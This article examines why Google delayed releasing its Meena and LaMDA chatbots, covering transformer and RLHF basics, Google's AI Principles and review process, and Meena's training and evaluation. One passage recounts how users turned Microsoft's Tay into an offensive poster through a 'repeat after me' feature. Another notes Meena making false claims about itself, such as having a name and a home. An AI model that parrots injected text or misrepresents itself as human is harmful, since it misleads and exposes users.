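# Google's unreleased Meena and LaMDA chatbots, and caution as a cause of delay in deploying AI

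## Background: the chatbots and the question of delay

Meena and LaMDA are chatbots that Google built before such chatbots became a mass product. Google described Meena in January 2020 and announced its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. It opened neither to the general public, except through a small demo app that people in the United States could sign up for from August 2022. Most people first talked to such a system through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released free on the web on 30 November 2022. Google responded with Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA and opened to its first public users in March 2023.

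The order of events is puzzling because the main technique behind ChatGPT came from Google. In June 2017 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The T in ChatGPT stands for this type of neural network. Google therefore had the design five years and five months before ChatGPT was released, and a strong chatbot of its own almost three years before. Some people who worked on Google's chatbots blame caution, saying that executives feared harm, embarrassment or damage to the search engine. Google says the chatbots were research prototypes and not yet fit for daily use. Both explanations can be partly true, and it is hard to tell how much of the delay each one accounts for.

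### The companies

Researchers at Google Brain, an AI research unit inside Google, built Meena. Noam Shazeer, a Brain researcher and co-inventor of the transformer, joined the project as it grew into LaMDA. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought, pursued artificial general intelligence, software that could match the full range of human mental abilities.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue from search advertising, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article that Fox Business republished. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives saw public AI demonstrations as a risk to that business and to Google's reputation.

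OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, entrepreneurs and investors including Elon Musk, were reacting partly to Google's growing influence in AI. OpenAI had no search engine to protect, but Microsoft, which ran the cloud computers on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT, had Bing. In February 2023, Microsoft announced that it would build OpenAI's technology into Bing.

### How the models work

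A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce sentences. A chatbot uses this process to continue the text of a conversation.

The network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a parameter, or weight, and training adjusts these numbers after wrong predictions until the predictions improve. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and the largest LaMDA model had 137 billion. GPT-3, an OpenAI predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion.

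Before 2017 most networks for language were recurrent: they read a sentence one word after another, and each step had to wait for the step before it. That made training hard to split across many chips. The transformer dropped the sequential reading and kept a device called attention, which lets every word draw directly on any other word. In "She walked to the river and sat on the bank", attention lets the network carry information from "river" into its representation of "bank", however many words stand between them. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

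Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax turns raw scores into weights. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. A computer can apply the formula to all words of a training text at once, so the design suited large machines.

The first application was translation. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Its English-to-German translations scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the previous best. In 2017, nobody had yet shown that the same network would work well as a chatbot.

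Developers build such a model in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. During pre-training, the network learns from an enormous body of text and becomes a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but only continues text. If asked a question, it may well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on a smaller, chosen dataset to adapt it to a particular use.

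Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model using people's preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 at OpenAI and named the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 requests. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model to favor answers that the reward model scored highly.

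Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred it 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a text in the request, InstructGPT made up information, which researchers call hallucination, in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on requests from its own customers, though raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. A hallucination rate of 21% is still high for anyone who wants facts.

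Like the transformer, RLHF was already several years old in 2022. Researchers had used it on simulated robots and Atari games from 2017, and later on text summaries.

### Capability lag and release lag

The time from an idea to its public release has two parts. Capability lag is the time from the idea to a system good enough to be useful, and release lag is the time from that system to its public release. Suppose an engineer has an idea in 2010 for a machine that reads handwritten letters aloud, has a reliable version in 2016, and sees it go on sale in 2019. The capability lag is six years and the release lag is three. A customer who knows only the first and last dates cannot tell whether the machine was hard to build or the company delayed its release.

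How the delay splits between capability lag and release lag depends on when the chatbots became good enough. If Meena was good enough in January 2020, the capability lag from the transformer was about two and a half years, and Google then took more than three years to release a chatbot to the public. If a useful chatbot needed something like InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022, the capability lag was nearly five years and OpenAI's release lag was about nine months. No measurement settles this alone, since "good enough" depends on the use. Occasional factual errors are more acceptable in a chatbot for idle conversation than in a search engine that people consult about medicines. A Google spokesman told the Journal that a working prototype in a laboratory is still far from something people can safely depend on every day. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has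 no stake in defending Google, similarly argues in *AI as Normal Technology* that, across the field, tests of a model do not reveal whether a product built on it is useful.

A long release lag for one model can also lengthen the capability lag of the next, because a company that doesn't release its model can't collect requests from outside users and must write its own examples. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their training requests from people who were already using earlier OpenAI models, and the last step of their method used only such requests, about 31,000 of them.

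Anyone forecasting how soon more advanced AI will spread needs to know which lag caused the delay. If the five years were mostly capability lag, they reflect the speed of research, and the forecaster should ask which ingredients are still missing and how fast people can find them. If a working chatbot spent three years inside Google, then outsiders' knowledge of the technology was three years out of date, and its release depended on the judgement of a few executives. Such judgements can change within months, as when Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

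After an AI product is released, people and firms still have to adopt it. Forecasters disagree about how long that takes, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews their disagreement. Those who expect slow diffusion think that regulators, liability, and the need to reorganise firms and build infrastructure will slow adoption however capable the systems become. Those who expect fast diffusion reply that advanced systems could adapt themselves to an organisation and solve their own deployment problems. They add that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so a slow start proves little, and that AI is already moving faster than electricity did.

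Uptake figures support the view that AI has spread quickly. The AI developer Anthropic (2025) put the share of American employees who use AI at work at 40%, double the 2023 figure, and noted that the internet took about five years to reach the level AI reached in two. But the 40% includes employees who reported any use at all, so it doesn't show that firms have reorganised around AI. The figures also start only after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how long usable systems had gone unreleased before it.

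### From prototype to product

Turning a working model into a product takes several steps, and a company can stop at any of them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, the trained network (such as GPT-3.5), from a system (such as ChatGPT), which adds an interface, filters for harmful content and other software.

Employees try the system first, and mistakes stay within the company. Next the company may admit outside testers, often academic researchers, who look for faults that the builders missed. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an earlier model, when it gave researchers a version and at first withheld the program from everyone else for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deception and abuse.

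A waiting list lets a company add users at its own pace. Applicants to OpenAI's list had to say what they wanted to do with the model, so OpenAI also learned about demand. Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive the reply. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Open access means that anyone with a web browser can use the system. Staged release means going through such steps on purpose, with each group of users larger than the one before.

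The steps need not come in this order, and a single launch date can be misleading. OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT to everyone at once as a free research preview, but paying customers could already use GPT-3 and InstructGPT through the API. OpenAI credited ChatGPT's safety measures partly to what it had learned from deploying earlier models, an approach it called "iterative deployment". LaMDA's release lag likewise depends on which step counts as release. Sign-ups for the demonstration app opened fifteen months after LaMDA was announced, and Bard opened twenty-two months after the announcement.

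OpenAI did not expect much from the launch of ChatGPT. Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes a press account in which one employee describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. The story of the pool comes from one person, but it fits the quiet launch, which many staff outside the project did not notice. It should also temper judgements of Google made with hindsight. When Google's executives turned down requests to release a chatbot, no one had measured how successful one would be, and even the highest guess at OpenAI was too low by a factor of ten.

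### Main dates, 2017 to 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer |
| June 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles |
| 28 January 2020 | Google describes Meena |
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, leaves Google |
| 18 May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA |
| November 2021 | Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer incorporate Character Technologies |
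| January 2022 | Google publishes the LaMDA paper |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper |
| 11 May 2022 | Google announces LaMDA 2 and the AI Test Kitchen app |
| 11 June 2022 | The Washington Post reports Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA is sentient |
| 22 July 2022 | Google fires Lemoine |
| August 2022 | Google opens sign-ups for AI Test Kitchen in the United States |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
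| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents Bing with OpenAI's technology |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens early access to Bard |

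## 2015 to 2019: public failures and Google's rules for AI

Before Google had a chatbot to release, its executives had seen several AI products embarrass their makers in public, including one of Google's own. Google Photos, which sorts a user's pictures by what they show, launched in May 2015. A month later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, posted a screenshot in which the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, also Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and deleted the label. It still had no fix it trusted more in January 2018, when the magazine Wired found that searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing, even in collections that contained pictures of apes.

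That remedy only works for software that chooses from a fixed list of labels. Developers cannot block in advance every offensive or false sentence that a language model might produce.

### Tay and Duplex

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, and Microsoft designed it to adapt to the people who wrote to it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets before Microsoft shut it down, one day after the launch.

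Users steered Tay partly through a feature that required no learning. Anyone who wrote "repeat after me" could make Tay post whatever words came next, as Walker (2016) explained in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*. Microsoft apparently had not installed an automatic filter for racist terms and common expletives, according to Fortune (2016). Such a filter would have caught only some of the objectionable tweets, though. One that Neff and Nagy quote described the moon landings as a hoax, without using any word that anyone would ban. Neff and Nagy studied how people talked about Tay, not its code, so it is unclear how many of the offensive tweets were repetition and how many Tay composed.

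Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) quotes Microsoft's first statement, which blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologised and took more of the blame, writing that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since Tay used the technology of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with 40 million users by Microsoft's count. But XiaoIce's users had wanted a pleasant chat, and that experience had not prepared Microsoft for people trying to break Tay.

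In May 2018 Google provoked an outcry with a product that worked. At the company's developer conference its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a program that phones businesses on a user's behalf. In one, Duplex booked a haircut, saying "um" and "mm-hmm", and the salon employee gave no sign of noticing that the caller was a machine. Critics said that Google was deceiving the people who picked up the phone, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Duplex could handle only a few tasks, such as bookings and questions about opening hours, and its engineers wrote that it could not hold a general conversation. The objection about deception would apply more strongly to a chatbot that could hold a general conversation.

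These episodes establish what Google's executives knew by 2018. That they caused any particular refusal later on is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's written rules came out of a different dispute, over Project Maven, in which Google supplied the Pentagon with AI for analysing drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Trends reported more than 4,000 signatures. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the AI Principles.

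Accounts differ on how much the protest influenced Google's AI principles. According to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Google developed the principles after it received the petition. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* says work on an "ethical charter" began in 2017, before the petition. Both may be right. The protest would explain the timing and the prominence of weapons in the text, and an existing draft would explain how Google could publish general rules on bias and privacy so soon afterwards.

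Google set out seven objectives. It believed that AI should:

1. be socially beneficial, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, for instance by race, gender, income or political belief;
3. be built and tested for safety;
4. be accountable to people, with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal;
5. incorporate privacy into its design;
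6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence;
7. be available for uses that accord with these principles.

Google also ruled out four kinds of use, a list it dropped in February 2025. It would not build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms, or anything whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The fourth ban covered technologies likely to cause "overall harm", but Google reserved the right to go ahead, with safeguards, where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

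Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and products. They allowed much of Google's military business to continue. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reports that he said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google published the principles a month after the Duplex demonstration, but none of the seven objectives explicitly requires a machine to disclose that it is a machine.

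### How a review works

Most of what outsiders know about how Google enforces its principles comes from the company's own yearly reports. A project first goes to specialists in its own product team, who handle issues such as privacy and abuse. If they have trouble settling the ethical problems, the project gets a formal review. Any Google employee can request one for a product, a research paper, a partnership or another idea, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). A central team also checks planned research and customer deals and selects those risky enough to need a review even if nobody has requested one.

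This central team, which Google calls Responsible Innovation, started with about half a dozen full-time employees. It draws on ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists, lawyers and engineers, some of them part-time. The reviewers decide which principles apply to a project and estimate the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes. They also look for earlier decisions on similar projects, a method that Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares to case law. When they lack the knowledge, they consult specialists inside the company and sometimes outside it.

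When Google's reviewers considered text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in a lifelike voice, they asked who would benefit and found large gains for people with disabilities. They then asked what a malicious user could do with it, listed impersonation, defamation and manipulated recordings, and considered which barriers would make such misuse harder. By 2022 Google had defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says reviewers should also consider the harm of not launching, for example when patients go without a medical tool that would have helped them.

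In ordinary cases, the central team decides how to proceed, and the project team builds the agreed safeguards into its plans. Cases that are especially difficult or could affect several products go to a council of senior executives, which can order large changes or stop the project. Google later named the council the Advanced Technology Review Council. Its members rotate and come from product, research and business.

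In December 2018 Google promised an external advisory group, and in March 2019 it announced one. It dissolved the group little more than a week later, after employees protested against one of the members. From then on, outside experts could advise on individual cases, but Google's executives made the final decisions.

Google had done more than 100 reviews by December 2018, six months after publishing the principles. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reports "hundreds" in the first year, and the reports for 2020 and 2022 use the same word. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500, more than double the number the year before. Google has been less exact about refusals. In 2018 it mentioned "a small number" of cases in which it had held a function back, and in 2022 it wrote that most projects got approval if they adopted the reviewers' suggestions.

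It is also uncertain how many risky projects reached the reviewers early. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who would claim days later that LaMDA was sentient, told Tech Brew for *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that some teams, such as YouTube and Safe Search, actively sought out ethics reviews, but he considered them the exception. That is one employee's impression, but he was not simply criticizing the company, since he also thought its ethics work was "heading in the right direction".

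### Products that Google refused or narrowed

Facial recognition is the clearest published case. Customers in several industries had been asking for it from Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing and software. In 2018 the Cloud reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose version, and the executive council agreed. Google then developed a much narrower product, which recognises celebrities in professionally made video so that media companies can search their archives. Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights organisation, examined it for Google and warned that customers could use it for surveillance. Google therefore sold it only to customers it had vetted, defined "celebrity" narrowly and prevented customers from adding faces. Celebrities can opt out.

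Google's decisions on text-to-speech more closely resemble its later handling of chatbots. A research group had written a paper on a system that could learn a new voice from much less data than earlier systems needed. The reviewers let the group publish it because the method needed good recordings and listeners could still tell the imitation from the real speaker. They later approved the technology for Google's own products, with the user's consent and security measures on the device. They did not allow Google to release the models openly, because someone might use them to make deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or videos of real people). Google explained this reasoning in July 2020.

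The reviewers made a similar decision about a study of how to fool deepfake detectors. Google published the paper but withheld the model. In both cases, caution kept outsiders from getting the working system but did not stop the research, and competitors could still read the paper.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI tried another kind of caution, releasing a model in stages. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. Between releases it gave larger versions to outside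 researchers and watched for misuse.

Some of the findings supported the worry. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so most of the gain came between the two smaller versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for a chosen ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Yet OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already released.

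OpenAI concluded that releasing GPT-2 in stages had been worthwhile, because it gave people time to study each version before the next came out. Many researchers outside OpenAI disagreed. They thought that the danger was exaggerated, and that withholding the full model mainly hindered other scientists and attracted publicity. The delay had only a brief effect, because in August 2019 two students from Brown University published their own model of the same size. The lack of observed misuse does not show who was right, since GPT-2 may have been harmless, too weak to be worth misusing, or misused in ways that nobody detected.

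The experiment was relevant to a company deciding about a chatbot because OpenAI had committed itself to a next step, and each release produced evidence for the decision that followed. Google's published review process could also lead to limited access, as it did for celebrity recognition, but it set no date for reconsidering a project that the council held back.

### Which rules could stop a chatbot

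Google's four forbidden uses did not include chatbots for everyday conversation. Of the seven objectives, the one on unfair bias had the most force, since reviewers had already applied it to a product. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee turned down software for judging creditworthiness under that objective, because it could disadvantage people by gender or race. Language models learn stereotypes from the web text they train on, so reviewers could raise the same objection to a chatbot. In 2022 Google raised it against Imagen, its model for making pictures from written descriptions, and decided not to release the model. Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes.

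The other relevant objectives were too vague to determine whether a chatbot should be released. Accuracy appears only in the explanatory text, where Google promised to "strive to make high-quality and accurate information readily available" but set no acceptable error rate. A reviewer could have argued for or against releasing a chatbot that hallucinated as often as InstructGPT without contradicting the principles. The commitment that systems would be "appropriately cautious" also allowed either argument.

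Objective 7 listed factors for judging a release, including whether a technology is unique and how large its impact will be. Both weigh against being the first to release a capable chatbot, especially for a company with as many users as Google. Once a rival has released one, the uniqueness factor no longer applies.

Google admitted in 2018 that the principles were "intentionally high-level", to leave room for changing circumstances. The seven objectives and four exclusions stayed the same in the reports from 2019 to 2023. Under the same text, Google kept Meena from the public and later released Bard, having become willing to accept more risk after ChatGPT. The chatbots had also improved in the meantime, so Google's greater tolerance for risk was not the only reason for the change. But the wording of the principles alone cannot have determined the outcome.

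Google's review procedure could stop a chatbot because it gave a small group of executives the power to reject it. In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council used that power on all large language models, ruling that research could continue "cautiously" but that none should launch without a full review. Google described the council's task as weighing business opportunities against ethical risks, and drew its members partly from the business side. A refusal could therefore come from concern for users, for Google or for both, and Google's AI principles were broad enough to justify it in every case.

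## 2020: Meena and the first refusal to release it

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer working on YouTube, at around the time Google published its AI Principles. He had dreamed since childhood of computers that could hold a convincing conversation, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Fox Business republished. Business Insider (2023) quotes Noam Shazeer as saying that De Freitas joined Google in 2016 after reading some of its papers on language, and that he "did not get a lot of headcount". So he worked on the chatbot in his "20% time", a Google programme that let employees spend part of their week on side projects. He then recruited what Shazeer called "an army of 20% helpers who were ignoring their day jobs".

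In Shazeer and Wang (2023), *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, Shazeer adds that De Freitas called him in "in 2019 or 2020", when the system was already very good. By the time he told these stories, Shazeer and De Freitas were running a chatbot company together, so both stood to benefit from the story of a neglected inventor. The second interview appeared on the website of a venture capital firm that had invested in the company. Still, Shazeer's version fits the Journal's account, in which the project stayed secret for years while some employees worried about a repeat of Tay. De Freitas was also not the first person at Google to work on chatbots. Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist Google hired in 2013, worked on several there, including Danielle, which he based on a novel he was writing.

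*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) first made Meena public in January 2020. Adiwardana is De Freitas, who used another of his surnames on the paper. The eleven authors also include Gaurav Nemade, the product manager who later told the Journal how Google refused to release the chatbot.

### One network and 867 million replies

The best-known chatbots of the time, such as Mitsuku and XiaoIce, were built by hand from rules, stored replies, databases, and a program that chose between them. Researchers had also trained single neural networks on conversations, but these often gave vague or senseless answers. Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to know whether a single network could work without the other parts if it were much larger and trained on much more text.

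Meena's training text came from public social-media conversations. These branch like trees, since a message can get several replies and each reply can get its own. The researchers treated every path through a tree as a conversation, and trained Meena to predict each message from up to seven messages before it.

Before training, the researchers removed messages of fewer than 2 or more than 128 tokens (words or fragments of words), messages with less than 70% letters, messages containing a web link, and messages from any account with "bot" in its name. They also removed text that occurred more than 100 times, replies that largely copied the message above, and messages that a commercial classifier flagged as possibly unsafe or offensive. When they removed a message, they also removed all the replies beneath it. None of the filters checked whether a message was true. The remaining 867 million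 pairs of context and response contained 40 billion words and took up 341 gigabytes, compared with 40 for GPT-2's training data.

Meena was an Evolved Transformer with 2.6 billion parameters. Google had found this variant of the transformer by automated search, in which a program generates many designs, tests them and builds new ones from the best ones. One encoder block processed the conversation so far, and 13 decoder blocks produced the reply. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explain in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Google's post announcing Meena, that a stronger decoder turned out to be the key to better conversation.

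The encoder could take in at most 128 tokens at a time, or about 85 words at the ratio of words to tokens in the training data, so Meena had no access to anything a user had written much earlier.

Training took 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUs, chips the company designs for neural networks. The system processed about four million tokens a second and went through the 61-billion-token dataset 164 times. Despite the dataset's size, the model began to fit its training text at the expense of new text, so the researchers randomly switched off a tenth of the network's internal signals during training.

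### Choosing a reply

Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's probabilities into a reply. Beam search approximately finds the most probable reply by building several sentences side by side and keeping only the most probable beginnings at each step. When the researchers used beam search and asked Meena "Why do you like the ocean?", the top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?" Most of the others were near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love it."

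Adiwardana and colleagues used a simpler procedure, sample-and-rank. The program writes 20 complete replies independently, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It then keeps the reply the model gives the highest probability.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the random choices are. The model gives each possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

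pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 88%. At 0.88, the value the researchers chose for Meena, it has 91%, and at 0.5 it has 98%. Low temperatures therefore favour common, safe words, while high ones make names and other rare words more likely, which makes replies more specific but also leads to more mistakes.

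For the ocean question, Adiwardana and colleagues printed ten sampled replies with their scores. Each score is the logarithm of the reply's probability, adjusted for length, so a score nearer zero means a more probable reply. The top reply, at −12.98, was about loving the beach and included the lines "I like that it doesn't have anything in it. Just open water." The second, at −14.03, was about moving to Hawaii to study marine biology. "It's pretty and soothing" ranked eighth, at −17.19.

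All ten beam-search replies scored between −1.70 and −3.31, which made them far more probable under the model than any of the sampled replies, but they were much duller. Ranking by probability helped only because random sampling had already produced varied replies. Increasing the number of samples from one to 20 raised Meena's conversation score by about ten percentage points, but its replies made less sense with 400 samples than with 20, probably because the larger pool contained more of the bland, highly probable sentences that beam search finds.

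### Perplexity and SSA

The researchers needed a quick way to compare versions of the model, and used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect model would score 1. The best Meena reached 10.2, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. The largest ordinary transformer the researchers could fit into memory reached 10.7 after the same number of training steps.

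Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicts well might still converse poorly. So the researchers also devised a human test, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

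The second question is meant to catch evasive replies. To show why it was needed, the researchers made a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of the program's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

Raters often disagreed. They gave the same label 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity, which is weak agreement after allowing for chance. But five people rated each reply, and the interactive score was stable, varying by only about one point when the researchers repeated the whole test seven times on the same model.

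In the interactive version of the test, people chatted with each system about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. These were the results:

| System | What it is | Interactive SSA |
|---|---|---|
| People | Google volunteers chatting with one another | 86% |
| Meena, full version | The model with tuned decoding and filters | 79% |
| Meena, base version | The model with plain sample-and-rank | 72% |
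| Mitsuku | Five-time winner of the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots | 56% |
| Cleverbot | A long-running web chatbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Microsoft's neural chatbot, with 762 million parameters | 48% |
| XiaoIce | The Chinese chatbot whose technology Microsoft used for Tay | 31% |

People scored 97% for sensibleness but only 75% for specificity, since they too say "that's nice".

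The comparison with XiaoIce is the weakest, as Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged. XiaoIce had no public interface for programs, so 29 Mandarin-speaking volunteers chatted with the public version on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Most of them shared one account, and they had no clear way to reset the chatbot between conversations. The XiaoIce team told the researchers that both problems make its replies worse, and that Weibo had recently offered only a limited version. XiaoIce's makers had also designed it to keep people coming back over months, and empathy may matter more for that than specificity. Volunteers found its replies empathetic but often generic. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that Meena was "arguably at an advantage" on SSA.

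The comparisons with the other rivals had smaller problems. The free web version of Mitsuku was not the prize-winning version, and Microsoft had not published DialoGPT's decoding program, so the Google team wrote its own. These problems could have shifted a rival's score by some points, but they are unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between Meena and the next best chatbot.

Meena's score rose from 72% to 79% in two steps. Changing the temperature to 1 and restricting each choice to the 40 most probable tokens brought it to 74%. The other five points came from a hand-written rule against repetition, even though Meena was meant to show that one network was enough. The base version repeated itself towards the end of about a third of conversations. In one example it answered question after question, including whether it was lying, with some form of "I'd love to go to Japan too." The rule discarded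 any candidate reply that shared a long stretch of words with an earlier turn.

The researchers were most encouraged to find that, across eight versions of Meena with different sizes and settings, those with lower perplexity had higher SSA scores. A straight line through the points accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). This was a surprise because earlier automatic measures of dialogue had matched human judgement poorly. If the trend continued, a model could converse like a person just by predicting text better, with no need for a new idea. Adiwardana and colleagues said that human-level SSA was "potentially within reach", but also that they did not know whether the trend would hold at lower perplexities. Their results could not settle this because they came from eight versions of one model, all trained on the same data.

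### What the score left out

SSA covers truth only loosely. The instructions told raters to mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense, but also to use common sense, and many false statements sound sensible. The fixed set of test questions used alongside the live chats was mostly small talk. The paper notes that the set had no questions like "how fast is a cheetah".

The conversations Google published contain plain errors. In one, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*. Asked for the main characters, it named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck, and asked which film they were in, it answered *The Runaways*. In other conversations it said that its name was Kimberly, or that it lived in southern Arizona or Wisconsin. Meena had learned from messages in which people described their own lives, and it produced similar descriptions when they fitted the conversation. Such replies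 score well on SSA, since an invented surfing habit is both sensible and specific. They would have been hard to reconcile with Google's promise that Duplex would identify itself as a machine.

The score also did not measure usefulness. When a user who felt ill asked for advice, Meena apologized for not being able to help, a reply that a rater could fairly call sensible. Adiwardana and colleagues listed question answering, reasoning, empathy and knowledge as things a later test might cover.

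The paper covers safety in one sentence, which explains that an additional classifier screened the full version's replies and automatically removed "potentially sensitive or toxic response candidates". The paper does not report how often the classifier removed a reply, how many bad replies it missed, or whether Meena wrote differently about different groups of people. Its closing discussion does not mention harm, bias or release.

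One of the examples of repetition also shows a safety problem, though the researchers presented it only as a flaw in the dialogue. A tester typed that they were "quite depressed" and asked for cheering up. Meena told a joke about a scarecrow "outstanding in his field" and then repeated the punchline for the rest of the conversation, even after the tester asked for no more jokes. The researchers chose this as a bad example, and the tester may not have been serious. But some users of a public chatbot would have been, and a filter for toxic language would not have blocked the scarecrow joke.

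### The request and the refusal

Nemade told the Journal that the team still asked to let outsiders use Meena, even if only through a limited release like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. He said Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. The Journal did not date the request, but Nemade worked on the chatbot until 2020, so it was made that year or earlier. 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* places it around the time of the paper.

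A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release "for various reasons over the years". This is vaguer than Nemade's version and allows for reasons other than the principles.

Nemade was a disappointed party speaking three years later, but Google's announcement of 28 January 2020 supports him. In it, Adiwardana and Luong wrote that safety and bias were a key focus and that, given the challenges, Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo". Nemade therefore did not invent these reasons after ChatGPT had made the refusal look like a mistake. It is unclear whether they were the real reasons, because executives who mainly feared embarrassment would have given much the same explanation, and Google has never published the review or the standard that Meena failed. If the reviewers had no more evidence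 on safety and bias than the paper contains, refusing was defensible, but they could easily have asked the team for the missing tests.

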